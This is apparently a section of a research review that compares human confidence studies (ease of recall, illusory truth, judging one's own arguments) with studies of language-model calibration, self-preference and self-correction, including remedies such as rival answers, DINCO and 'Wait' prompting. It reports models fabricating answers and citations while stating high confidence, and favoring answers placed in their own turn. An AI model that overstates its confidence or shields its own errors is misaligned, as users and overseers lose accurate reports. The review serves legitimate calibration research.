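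In the coding study, both judges could investigate at length, and judging afterward no longer had an advantage. In the AFCE comparison, answering mostly inflated the models' confidence. Those models probably wrote little reasoning in either format, since their accuracy hardly changed when they could reply only with option letters. Together, the results suggest that much of the benefit of judging afterward comes from reasoning and much of the inflation from the answer itself, but the studies used different models and tasks. A direct test would collect ratings from the question alone, after the reasoning, and after the final answer. Even this test would not cleanly separate the two effects in models that reason privately before writing, because they may solve the problem before giving their first rating.

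Some of the information a model gains by answering is available beforehand. Kale trained simple classifiers on the open models' activations to predict whether an answer would be right. On factual questions, AUROC was 0.696 with activations from before the answer and 0.756 with activations from after it. A third predictor, which used only the earlier activations but was trained to imitate the later classifier, reached 0.731, closing more than half of the gap. Kale ran the models at temperature 0, which always picks the most probable token, so the question largely determined the answer and a perfect judge could have predicted whether it would be right without seeing it. The models' stated confidence predicted correctness much less well than even the first classifier, which means that much of their difficulty lies in reporting what their activations already contain.

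### Authorship and fluency

None of these studies compares ratings before and after answering while also varying who appears to have written the answer or how predictable its text is. Kale's post-answer prompts call the answer "your answer", so any ownership bias can't be separated from the effect of what the model learned by answering. Selection also affects only the post-answer rating, because that is when the model judges the candidate it picked.

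Kaddour and colleagues came closest, in a side experiment on 25 tasks, but they varied the actual author of the patch and collected only ratings made afterward. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's patches 51%. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models favored GPT's patches, which succeeded more often than Gemini's over the full 100 tasks, 35% of the time against 22%. Quality could explain part of both gaps, though GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, which is more than the 13-point difference in success rates.

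The effect of fluency on these judgments is inferred from other experiments, such as those in which judges preferred predictable text. No one here measured how confidence changed with an answer's perplexity. The nearest evidence is mixed. Mason and Anand recorded token entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Outside citations, fabricated answers tended to have higher entropy. The models were thus less sure of their wording when they fabricated, yet they stated more confidence, the opposite of what we would expect if fluency raised confidence. Fabricated citations had lower entropy than real ones, so a citation the model produced easily was more likely to be false.

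Researchers could measure the effect by first recording a model's confidence when it is given only the question. They could then give it the same answer in two wordings, one more predictable than the other, and compare how much each wording changes that confidence.

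## Ease of recall and ownership in human confidence

People tend to be more confident in an answer that comes to mind easily. The idea that a language model might mistake predictable text for true text comes from psychologists' research on this tendency. Psychologists have also tested whether people judge an answer differently because it is their own, either by comparing people's confidence in their own answers with other people's confidence in the same answers, or by having people judge their own work without knowing it was theirs.

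### Answers that come to mind easily

In 1993 Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay made some answers easier to recall by having people read a list of them before a general knowledge test. The list contained the right answers to some questions and plausible wrong answers to others. People then took the test and rated their confidence in each answer. They gave the answers they had seen faster, more often and with more confidence, whether those answers were right or wrong.

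The researchers chose which answers people saw, so better knowledge can't explain the higher confidence in the wrong ones. But speed of recall may not be the only cause. Someone who vaguely remembers "Monroe" from the list could take that memory as a hint that it's the right answer.

People also seem to judge ease by comparison. The Psychonomic Society's *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?* describes experiments in which Pansky and Goldsmith gave people multiple-choice general-knowledge tests. Participants were more confident in an answer when it came to mind more easily than their answers to earlier questions. The same answer should therefore feel more certain after hard questions than after easy ones.

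People can even be least likely to remember later what they recall most easily now. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998), in *The Mismeasure of Memory*, looked for tasks in which this happens. In their first experiment, 79 students answered 20 trivia questions, pressing a key as soon as an answer came to mind. For each answer, they estimated the chance that they could write it on a blank sheet of paper 20 minutes later, without seeing the question again.

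Students expected to remember their fast answers best, but they remembered the slow ones best, probably because a long search is more memorable than a short one. The fastest quarter of the answers took 2.8 seconds on average, and the slowest quarter took 10 seconds. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, response time correlated at −0.35 with the students' predictions and at 0.13 with their actual recall. The predictions had almost no relationship to later recall (−0.04).

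In the second experiment, 103 students studied six lists of 13 words. After each list they wrote down the words they remembered, and most also estimated their chance of recalling each one again at the end of the session. The table groups the words by the order in which students first wrote them down:

| Order of first recall | Predicted chance of recalling it again | Recalled again |
|---|---|---|
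| First quarter | 52% | 49% |
| Second quarter | 53% | 62% |
| Third quarter | 51% | 62% |
| Last quarter | 42% | 60% |

Students tended to recall the last few words of a list first, while they were still fresh, but soon forgot them. Their predictions didn't account for this forgetting, and they were too pessimistic about the words that had taken the most effort.

Some people are better at discounting ease of recall when predicting what they will remember. In a third experiment, students studied lists of five word pairs and tried to recall one pair immediately after each list. They did best on the last pair in a list, but at the end of the session they remembered those pairs worst. Students with poor immediate recall predicted that they would remember the last pairs better, while students with good immediate recall did not.

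These students were predicting what they would remember, so the experiments don't directly measure confidence that an answer is right. But they do show that people use ease of recall as a cue to what they know, even when it misleads them. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of a student who decides she is ready for an exam because she can answer her flash cards quickly. If the exam calls for an essay, her speed is a poor guide to whether she can put the material together.

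### Judging by whatever comes to mind

Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, asked how people who can't recall a name can still feel sure that they know it. He argued that they try to recall the name and judge by how much comes to mind and how easily, and that they can't directly tell whether any of it is right. He rejected the theory that the mind has an internal monitor that detects whether a name is in memory without retrieving it.

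He tested this by having 30 students memorize strings of four consonants, such as FKDR. Each string appeared for one second. After 18 seconds of an unrelated task, the students reported as many letters as they could remember and estimated their chance of recognizing the string. They then tried to pick it out from eight strings. Confidence rose steadily with the number of letters they reported:

| Letters reported | Average estimate | Strings recognized |
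|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

Wrong letters raised confidence too. In 19 of Koriat's 20 comparisons between trials with the same number of right letters, students were more confident when they had reported more wrong ones, though they were usually less likely to recognize the string. In two trials, a student reported all four letters of the previous string, none of which belonged to the current one, and the estimates averaged 90%.

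The estimates were good overall because 88.8% of the letters the students reported were right. The total number of letters reported therefore correlated closely with the number of right ones (0.83) and not at all with the number of wrong ones (0.00). The scoring probably helped keep mistakes low, since a student who reported a single wrong letter lost all the points for that trial.

How familiar a question seems also affects people's feeling that they know the answer. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) propose in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* that familiarity affects this feeling first, and that what people can recall affects it later, only if the question seems familiar enough to be worth searching memory for an answer. A question about a famous person can therefore feel answerable before any answer has come to mind.

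### Why ease is usually a good guide

People who know a fact usually answer faster than people who are guessing, and people tend to recall either the right answer or nothing. Someone who judges answers by how easily they come to mind will therefore usually be right on ordinary questions.

Suppose someone feels sure of knowing the answer to a question whenever any answer comes to mind. On 100 ordinary questions, an answer comes to mind for 70 and is right for 60, so the feeling is justified 86% of the time. On 100 questions like "What is the capital of Australia?", which tempts many people to say Sydney, an answer comes to mind for 90 but is right for only 25, so the person follows the same rule but the feeling is justified only 28% of the time.

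In the 1970s, Koriat had people match English opposites with opposites in unfamiliar languages. Their more confident matches tended to be more accurate on items that most people got right, but less accurate on items that most people got wrong. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) extended this work to general knowledge. Questions that readily brought answers to mind gave people a stronger feeling of knowing, regardless of how well they later recognized the right answer.

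These results complicate comparisons of confidence across studies, because a person or a model can seem to judge its own knowledge very well on one set of questions and very badly on another without judging any differently.

### Repeated statements

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants.

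In 1992, Ian Begg and colleagues separated the effect of familiarity on belief from the effect of trust in the source. They paired statements with sources that people knew to be truthful or untruthful, and later had people rate the truth of those statements and of new ones. Remembering that a claim came from an untruthful source gave people a good reason to reject it. They still rated these claims as truer than new ones unless the sources were especially memorable, since a claim could feel familiar even to someone who had forgotten where it came from.

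Repetition may change how people respond as well as what they believe. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* used a statistical model of response times to separate the effects of repetition. Repetition made the questions easier to read, biased people toward answering "true", and helped them gather evidence for that answer faster. The last effect appeared only when the analysis counted reading time as part of the decision.

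Believing a repeated claim can be reasonable. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which it improves accuracy when a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. To see how this could work, suppose that there are two equally likely versions of a fact. A source gives the right version 80% of the time, and its errors on different occasions are unrelated. Hearing one version once justifies 80% confidence in it. Hearing the same version twice justifies

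$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 94\%.$$

This argument gives a model no reason to become more confident when it sees its earlier answer, because that answer is not a second, independent report.

### Teaching people that easy means false

If people trust ease because it usually goes with truth, they should stop trusting it once it goes with falsehood. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tested this by having people judge whether simple statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", were true and telling them whether they were right. True statements always appeared in low-contrast colors, which made them harder to read, and false statements in high-contrast colors. After learning this pattern, people tended to judge easy-to-read statements as false. In the third experiment, people who had learned the pattern with color also judged repeated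 statements to be less true.

Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, estimated the separate contributions of memory and ease of processing. They similarly concluded that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people can change how they interpret that ease.

However, color contrast may not be a good way to test this. In two online studies, *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* found that people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. Unkelbach's participants could therefore have learned a simple rule about color rather than about ease. The transfer to repetition counts against this, because a rule about color would not apply to repeated statements. But the lesson did not transfer when later experiments varied color and repetition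 independently, and people found it harder to learn when the training used repetition. People can clearly learn new cues to truth, but it is less certain that they have one general sense of ease whose meaning can be reversed.

### One's own argument in disguise

Moving an answer between the user turn and the assistant turn changes who a model treats as the author. People are harder to mislead about authorship because they remember what they said, but Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues did it in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They later evaluated arguments about the same problems that were presented as other participants' work, but one was their own.

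Some people noticed that the argument was their own. Among those who didn't, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected it. They were more likely to reject it when their original answer was wrong, so disguising the argument made them more discerning as well as more critical. GPT-5 likewise judged its own code patches more accurately in a fresh conversation.

The experiment may overstate the effect of authorship. The comparison excluded people who noticed the switch, and they may have remembered their arguments because they had thought harder about them. The researchers also led the remaining participants to believe that they had originally given a different answer. These participants may have rejected their real argument partly to defend that answer.

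Linda Henkel and Mara Mather (2007) found that false beliefs about a choice also affect memory. People chose between options with good and bad features, and the researchers later misinformed some of them about which option they had picked. When these people recalled the options, they attributed more of the good features to the one they believed they had chosen, even though they had turned it down. Models similarly raise their ratings of answers that researchers have planted in the models' own turns, although Henkel and Mather measured memory for features, not confidence in a fact.

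### When people trust their own answers less

Producing an answer can also lower confidence in it. In 1994 Derek Koehler had some people come up with an answer, such as the film most likely to win the Oscar for Best Picture, and state the probability that it was right. They were less confident than people who judged the same answers without having produced them. On general knowledge questions without listed options, the people who produced the answers were also better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

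Koehler's explanation, described in *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers* (Koehler and Harvey, 1997), is that people who produce an answer have often considered several and still have the rejected ones in mind when they judge the one they chose. An observer sees only the chosen answer and weighs it against a vague "something else".

Koehler and Amos Tversky built this idea into support theory. The probability that a person gives to an answer *A* depends on how much support the person sees for it and for the alternative:

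$$P(A) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(\text{not } A)}.$$

People usually see more support for the possibility that an answer is wrong when they break that possibility into specific alternatives. Suppose an observer sees 4 units of support for "James Monroe" and 4 for "someone else", and so gives Monroe 50%. The person who proposed Monroe also sees 4 units for him, but had thought of Jefferson, Madison and Adams too, and sees 3, 2 and 2 units for them. The alternatives add up to 7 units, so this person gives Monroe 4/11, or 36%.

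Two of Koehler's other results fit this explanation. When everyone could see the same list of options, people were more confident in the option they had chosen than observers were. When people did an unrelated task before rating their answers, their confidence rose to about the observers' level, presumably because they no longer had the rejected alternatives in mind.

### Three tasks with different results

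In 1990 Nigel Harvey and Peter Ayton had reported the opposite of Koehler's main result. In their simulated clinic, people who played psychiatrists were more confident in their treatments than people who played nurses and watched. Koehler and Harvey looked for the reason by giving people three different tasks:

- In the first, people identified 60 countries from their outlines and a few facts, such as population and literacy rate.
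- In the second, they guessed the years of 100 historical events, and everyone judged whether the true year fell within a range around the guess.
- The third was a version of the clinic, in which people prescribed drugs to keep simulated patients' moods within a target range and saw the result after each dose.

Some observers only judged the answers, while others first wrote down an answer or treatment of their own. The average ratings were:

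| Task | Actual success | Person who answered | Observer | Observer who also gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 32% | 38% | 50% | 52% |
| Dates | 23% | 43% | 47% | 48% |
| Simulated clinic | 27% | 60% | 53% | 55% |

Compared with the people who answered, observers were clearly more confident about the countries, slightly but not significantly more confident about the dates, and less confident in the clinic. Observers' average confidence stayed close to 50% throughout, while the answerers' ranged from 38% to 60%.

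Koehler and Harvey suggest that two influences push confidence in opposite directions. Thinking of alternatives makes people doubt their own answers. But people also choose the answer that their own evidence favors most, and an observer with different knowledge will usually find that answer less convincing. Thinking of alternatives should lower confidence most when people have to search memory for separate candidates, as they do with countries. It should matter less with dates, because people can treat every year outside the range as either too early or too late without considering particular years.

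This explanation is tentative because the clinic differed from the other tasks in many ways, including the feedback people received and the control they had over the result. Social pressure might also matter. People may state low confidence in a factual answer to avoid blame if it is wrong, but high confidence in a treatment to justify prescribing it.

Some results also went against the explanation. A delay between answering and rating, filled with more questions of the same kind, did not raise people's confidence in their answers, and observers who came up with an alternative were no less confident than those who didn't. Koehler and Harvey think the first answer influenced the alternative. In one version of the date task, observers' own guesses differed from the guess they had just seen by an average of 82 years, compared with 167 years between guesses by people who had not seen each other's.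 An observer who does not notice this influence may take the similarity as a sign that the first guess was about right.

### Considering alternatives and defending a choice

Koehler's 1994 result appears to conflict with his 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. According to the review, people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident in it because they temporarily assume it is true and look at how well it fits the evidence.

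The two can be reconciled, because an observer who receives a single answer is likely to start by assuming it is true, while someone still searching for an answer has to compare several. After choosing one, though, the searcher may start defending it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, proposed that people are overconfident partly because they try to justify the answer they have chosen, focusing on evidence for it and disregarding evidence against it.

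So producing an answer may lower a person's confidence if they still have the rejected alternatives in mind, and raise it if they then build a case for the answer. Trouche's participants had written down arguments for their answers, which may be one reason they accepted reasoning that they later rejected when it seemed to come from someone else.

### Confidence before and after a decision

Marta Siedlecka and colleagues (2016) varied when people rated their confidence. People worked on anagrams, then saw a word and decided whether it was the solution. Some rated their confidence before they saw the word, some after seeing it but before deciding, and some after deciding. Confidence was related to accuracy in every case, but less strongly when people rated it before deciding.

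This pattern appeared even though the researchers supplied the word and people did not have to produce an answer. Making a decision seems to have improved their judgment. This could happen if people treat their own choices as evidence, which is the idea behind Fleming and Daw's theory. Or people may have kept working on the anagram while they decided, and so had more information afterward.

Most of the models Kale tested also gave more informative ratings after answering than before, but they had worked through the whole problem in between. The anagram comparison is narrower, because some people who gave a rating before deciding had already seen the word. Only the people in the Carnegie Mellon study corrected their estimates of their overall scores afterward.

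### Speed of recall and perplexity

A person who takes ten seconds to recall a name can notice the delay. A language model does about the same amount of computation for each token, so it produces a low-confidence one-word answer as quickly as a high-confidence one. Models that reason in writing before they answer can spend longer on hard questions, so the length of their reasoning may match a person's recall time more closely than perplexity does.

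When a model reads someone else's text, low perplexity is most like the ease with which people read a familiar statement. When it writes an answer, a high probability for that answer is more like ease of recall. Psychologists study these two kinds of ease with different experiments, but a single perplexity figure does not distinguish them.

The evidence that ease of recall raises confidence is stronger for people than for language models. Kelley and Lindsay made some answers easier to recall, and people's confidence in them rose. The results for models are mostly correlations, such as judges' preference for predictable text and the weak link between token probabilities and stated confidence. Researchers could adapt Kelley and Lindsay's design by putting "Monroe" in an unrelated list of words early in a prompt, then asking the model who the third US president was and how confident it is. The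 model might take the list as a hint, as Kelley and Lindsay's participants might have.

People and models can show the same pattern for different reasons. On misleading items, Koriat's participants were more confident in their wrong matches than in their right ones, and the small models tested by Mason and Anand rated fabrications above true answers. But ease is a poor explanation for the models' ratings, because the models tended to be less certain of their wording when they fabricated, except in citations. Perplexity is therefore an analogy for human fluency, and the best direct measurements in models support it only weakly.

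### Remembering an answer and reading a transcript

A person who judges their own earlier answer may remember the doubts they had and the alternatives they rejected, but a model has the transcript, which includes alternatives only if someone wrote them down. On Koehler's account, a model that rates its own short answer is in much the same position as a human observer, who sees one answer and no alternatives.

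This comparison could help explain why models are often overconfident in an answer whichever turn it appears in. It would also explain why showing a model several of its own attempts improved its P(True) in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, since the other attempts make the alternatives visible. However, those experiments were not designed to test support theory, and the improvement may also have come from the attempts showing how consistently the model answers.

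Koehler's account cannot explain ownership bias, because the alternatives, if any, are the same in both turns. With listed options, people and models both tend to be more confident in what they take to be their own choice. On open-ended questions, the people who named countries were less confident in their answers than observers were, while the models tested by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues were more confident when the answer was in their own turn. But Koehler and Harvey compared different people, whereas each model rated the answer in both positions.

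The experiment with disguised arguments is a closer match because the same person wrote and later judged the argument. People were more critical of their own argument when they thought it came from someone else, and models similarly give an answer a lower rating when it appears in the user turn. Researchers measured the effect in people by whether they accepted the argument, and in models by numerical confidence.

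That effect may still have different causes in people and models. A person can check a claim about authorship against memory, which is how some of Trouche's participants caught the switch. St. Amand and colleagues placed another model's text in models' own turns, and the models mostly failed to detect it.

### Learned cues and training

People learn from experience which cues to trust. Koriat (2008) describes the view that people judge their own knowledge from cues that are somewhat valid, largely automatically and without awareness. Unkelbach's experiments suggest that a short period of feedback can change how people use such a cue.

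A language model could learn to rely on predictability in a similar way, because more predictable answers are somewhat more likely to be right. But learning to predict text doesn't directly teach a model to use predictability when rating its confidence. Training that rewards accurate ratings could teach this, since it favors any cue that improves accuracy. The studies of perplexity by Wataoka and colleagues and by Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested finished models, so they can't show how a preference for predictable text arose. To find out, researchers could adapt the human experiment by training a model on questions whose predictable answers are usually false, then testing whether it gives predictable answers lower ratings on new questions.

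An answer's position in the conversation could be a learned cue too. Companies train chat models on conversations in which the assistant turns contain mostly good replies, while the user turns contain questions, mistakes and half-remembered facts. A model might learn from this that a statement in an assistant turn is more likely to be true. It would then rate "James Monroe" higher in an assistant turn for much the same reason that people believe a repeated claim, without any attachment to the answer as its own. This would also explain why planted answers get higher ratings. It fits less well with the result for Gemma 3 12B, which stopped favoring its earlier answer when the prompt attributed that answer to another model.

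## Attempts to reduce the bias and what they show about its cause

If a remedy changes one thing and the bias shrinks, that thing probably contributed to the bias. Moving an answer to the user turn changes its apparent author, and asking the model for its confidence without an answer removes the answer. Other remedies include showing the model rival answers, prompting it to doubt what it wrote, having a different model do the checking, disguising the writing, and retraining the model.

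### Listing rival answers

If Koehler's account holds for models, a model should doubt an answer more when it can see rival answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, listed them in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and asked the model whether a particular one was true. For the question about the third US president, the list was Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington, and the model had to judge whether Monroe was correct.

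The list improved the models' judgments on all the tasks with short answers. It helped less with computer programs and written-out solutions to arithmetic problems. The drawback is that the model has to produce five answers instead of one.

Jefferson appears twice on the list and Monroe once, so a model could rate Monroe as less likely to be correct just by counting. Listing each distinct answer once would show whether seeing the alternatives helps without the repetition. The improvement doesn't depend on presenting an answer as someone else's, because the model had written all five.

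Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, argue that overconfidence comes partly from models' trust in their own output. Their remedy makes a model argue for every option before it rates any of them:

1. For each possible answer, the model writes a justification for why it could be correct.
2. A second prompt presents all the justifications and asks for the most likely answers, with a probability for each.
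3. The researchers repeat the second step with the justifications in different orders and average the results.

The closest comparison is a prompt that asks for the same list of probabilities without the justifications. The results for GPT-3.5 were:

| Task | AUROC without | AUROC with | ECE without | ECE with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.242 | 0.045 |
| Product reviews (Flipkart) | 0.793 | 0.813 | 0.131 | 0.015 |
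| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 0.636 | 0.779 | 0.089 | 0.157 |
| The same task with misleading wording (HANS) | 0.533 | 0.699 | 0.273 | 0.022 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 0.694 | 0.835 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 0.768 | 0.834 | 0.060 | 0.016 |

The extra text alone doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers replaced the justifications with an equal number of ordinary reasoning passages, AUROC fell on every task, dropping to 0.537 on HANS. Ordinary reasoning can keep returning to the answer the model already favors, while writing justifications makes the model argue for each competing answer. Results on SNLI and HANS were also much worse when the researchers showed the model one justification at a time and averaged its ratings, so on those tasks the model benefited from comparing the justifications.

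This supports the idea that considering alternatives reduces overconfidence, but it doesn't test whether ownership matters, because Li and colleagues never changed the apparent author of an answer. The method also needs a fixed set of options, and it doesn't help every model. For Zhipu AI's GLM-4, AUROC on CommonsenseQA was 0.725 with the justifications and 0.723 without them. Sampling several reasoned answers and counting how many agreed gave an AUROC of 0.831.

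### Rescaling confidence across rivals

Open-ended questions don't list possible answers, so *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) has the model write rival answers. The model then rates its confidence in each answer in a separate prompt, so it can't adjust the ratings to add up to 100%.

Suppose it rates Monroe at 80%, Jefferson at 70% and Adams at 50%. Only one of them can be right, but the ratings total 200%. Dividing each by the total gives 40%, 35% and 25%. In general, if *f*(*c*) is the rating of answer *c*,

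$$f_{\text{rescaled}}(c) = \frac{f(c)}{\max\bigl(1,\ \sum_{c'} f(c')\bigr)}.$$

The maximum leaves the ratings alone when they total less than 100%, since the right answer may be missing from the list.

Rescaling keeps the order of answers to one question but can change the order across questions. If the model rates its answer to another question at 80%, the same as Monroe, and two rivals at 5% each, the total is 90% and the answer stays at 80%, while Monroe falls to 40%. Rescaling can therefore improve AUROC as well as ECE, whereas subtracting the same amount from every rating cannot improve AUROC.

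A small additional model checks which answers really contradict one another, so that "Washington" and "George Washington" don't count as rivals. Without that check, rescaling raised Qwen3 8B's ECE to 0.358, worse than the 0.240 it had with no rescaling. The full method, called DINCO, averages the rescaled rating with the share of sampled answers that agree. Qwen3 8B answered trivia questions, and GPT-4.1 answered the harder questions in SimpleQA:

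| Method | Qwen3 8B, ECE | Qwen3 8B, AUROC | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| P(True), rescaled | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

For Qwen3 8B, DINCO took 32% more computation than sampling ten answers, but sampling 100 answers still did not match DINCO's calibration. DINCO works less well without access to token probabilities. GPT-4.1's AUROC was then 0.605, lower than with plain P(True).

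Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the inflated ratings to suggestibility, meaning that a model that knows little about a topic treats a claim's presence in the prompt as evidence for it. They assume that this multiplies the ratings of all rival answers to a question by about the same factor, so dividing each rating by the total removes the inflation. In a test on 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3 8B's ratings of ten candidate answers added up to more, on average, for questions it got wrong than for those it got right. Suggestibility could also explain why the models tested by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave four options ratings that totaled well above 100% even in the user turn.

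Rescaling a model's ratings to total 100% would leave much of any bias toward its own answer in place. Suppose a model's underlying confidence is 40% for Monroe, 35% for Jefferson and 25% for Adams, but it doubles Monroe's rating to 80% because Monroe is its own answer. The ratings then total 140%, and rescaling lowers Monroe's to 57%, which is still well above 40%. Rescaling corrects inflation that affects all the candidate answers, so its success suggests that much of the overconfidence in factual answers comes from this shared inflation.

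### Errors a model corrects only for the user

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error without being asked. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, and the model replies. In the other, "The answer is 3" is already at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The table shows how often 14 open models without special reasoning training reached the right answer:

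| Planted errors | In the user's message | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school arithmetic problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder mathematics problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and defines it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{success when the error is in the model's turn}}{\text{success when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

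The average blind spot was 64.5%. This is the relative drop in corrections when an error is in the model's own turn instead of a user's message, not the share of errors missed. For example, a model that fixes 80% of errors in users' messages and 28% in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two proprietary models tested, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

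The two versions differ in more than the apparent author of the error. A user's message calls for a reply, but a model can end its own turn after a complete sentence, as it does in Tsui's example. Nobody asks the model whether the answer is right, so leaving an error in place doesn't show that the model is confident in the answer. Tsui points out that the text's role and position change together, and limits the conclusion to conversational role rather than authorship.

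"Wait" makes the model continue and suggests that something is wrong, but it doesn't change who wrote the answer. Its success shows that the models could often fix errors they would otherwise have left. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well on the mathematics problems. Every planted answer in the benchmark is wrong, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

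### How the errors were chosen

In the main test, the trivial questions had simple slips such as an off-by-one answer, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into the arithmetic solutions, and the harder problems came with mistakes from earlier model-written solutions. None of these errors was chosen because the tested model had made it. Planting errors lets Tsui check that a model can fix them, but it also means, as Tsui says, that 64.5% does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

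Tsui also tested models on mistakes they had actually made and left uncorrected. This selection makes the success rate in the model's own turn zero, so the formula gives a blind spot of 100% if the model catches even one of these mistakes in a user's message. Tsui therefore reports only the share caught in user messages, which ranged from 4.3% to 10.8%.

Even this share could arise if role had no effect. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of catching one of its errors each time it looks, wherever the error appears. If researchers collect 100 errors it missed and show them again in user messages, it will catch about ten. To test whether role matters, researchers would also need to give the model a second look with the error still in its own turn. The result still shows that the models knew enough to catch some of the errors they had missed.

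### A mathematical account of the blind spot

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, proposed a mathematical explanation. They represent the model's internal state at step *t* by a list of numbers, *h*ₜ. A small disturbance to one state changes the next according to a matrix *J*ₜ, and the effect over *T* steps is the product of these matrices:

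$$J_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}, \qquad F_T = J_T \cdots J_2 J_1.$$

The spectral radius ρ of *F*ₜ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions. If ρ is below 1, repeatedly multiplying by the matrix eventually shrinks any disturbance toward zero. According to the paper's main theorem, a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because its own errors then persist or grow and distort its later predictions.

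The theorem assumes that the matrices have bounded size, that the largest eigenvalue is not repeated, and that each state equals the previous state plus a smooth update. The last assumption doesn't fit a transformer, the usual design of a language model. A transformer adds updates from layer to layer within each token, but each token also draws on all earlier tokens through attention, not only on the state just before it.

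The proof also treats the model's own error as a disturbance of its state and the user's error as text in the prompt. Tsui inserted both errors as text, so the proof compares two situations that the benchmark does not. Nor does the spectral radius determine what happens in a single pass. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has a spectral radius of 0.5, yet it turns the disturbance (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is ten times as large. And an error with a growing effect might be easier to notice, not harder.

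A second theorem concerns words such as "Wait". If κ is the relative size of the change that a word makes to the model's state, the word is supposed to trigger correction exactly when

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

When ρ is 1 or more, the right side is zero or negative, so any word that changes the state should work. The condition is therefore uninformative in exactly the cases where the theory predicts a blind spot, as Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge. To explain why "Wait" works, they use ρ = 0.95, for which their first theorem predicts no blind spot. The derivation also requires κ to be *below* this threshold, but the theorem states the reverse.

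Petrova and Vejsiu report spectral radii of 1.22 and 1.31 for two ordinary chat models with blind spots above 60%, and 0.74 and 0.81 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%. Even if these measurements are sound, developers trained the two pairs of models differently, which could affect both the spectral radius and the blind spot.

### Training and steering

Tsui attributes the bias to training data. In five common collections of chat examples, the median example contains no words that mark a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. A model trained only on the first kind gets few examples of an assistant making a mistake and then fixing it.

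To test this, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples. The model's blind spot fell by 76.0% on average, and on the arithmetic problems its success rate at correcting errors in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Over 98% of the examples were not mathematical, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of re-examining its work.

The training also lowered the model's success with errors in users' messages, from 65.2% to 55.6% on the arithmetic problems and from 79.7% to 67.8% on the trivial questions. These losses also narrow the gap, so the 76.0% figure overstates the improvement.

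Tsui then changed the model's activations directly. The average difference between activations for errors in the model's turn and errors in the user's message gave a direction associated with conversational role. Shifting Llama's activations along this direction toward the user side raised its success on the arithmetic problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. With a stronger shift, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a user.

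The steering result is causal evidence that conversational role affects correction, at least in the two small models tested. "Wait" barely moved activations in this direction, so it must work another way. Neither result shows that role changes a model's belief in the answer, since training may only have taught the model not to interrupt itself. Applying the same shift while a model rates its confidence would help distinguish these explanations.

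St. Amand and colleagues trained judges to identify another model's text as their own. This training can move a judge's preference from one author to another, but it doesn't remove the preference.

### Asking a different model

Tsui suggests passing a model's output to other agents, so that they receive its errors as someone else's text. If the second agent is a copy of the same model, this changes only the role and the context. A different model also has different knowledge, so its success doesn't show that the first model failed because the text was its own. GPT-5 ranked its own code patches almost perfectly in a fresh conversation, without using another model.

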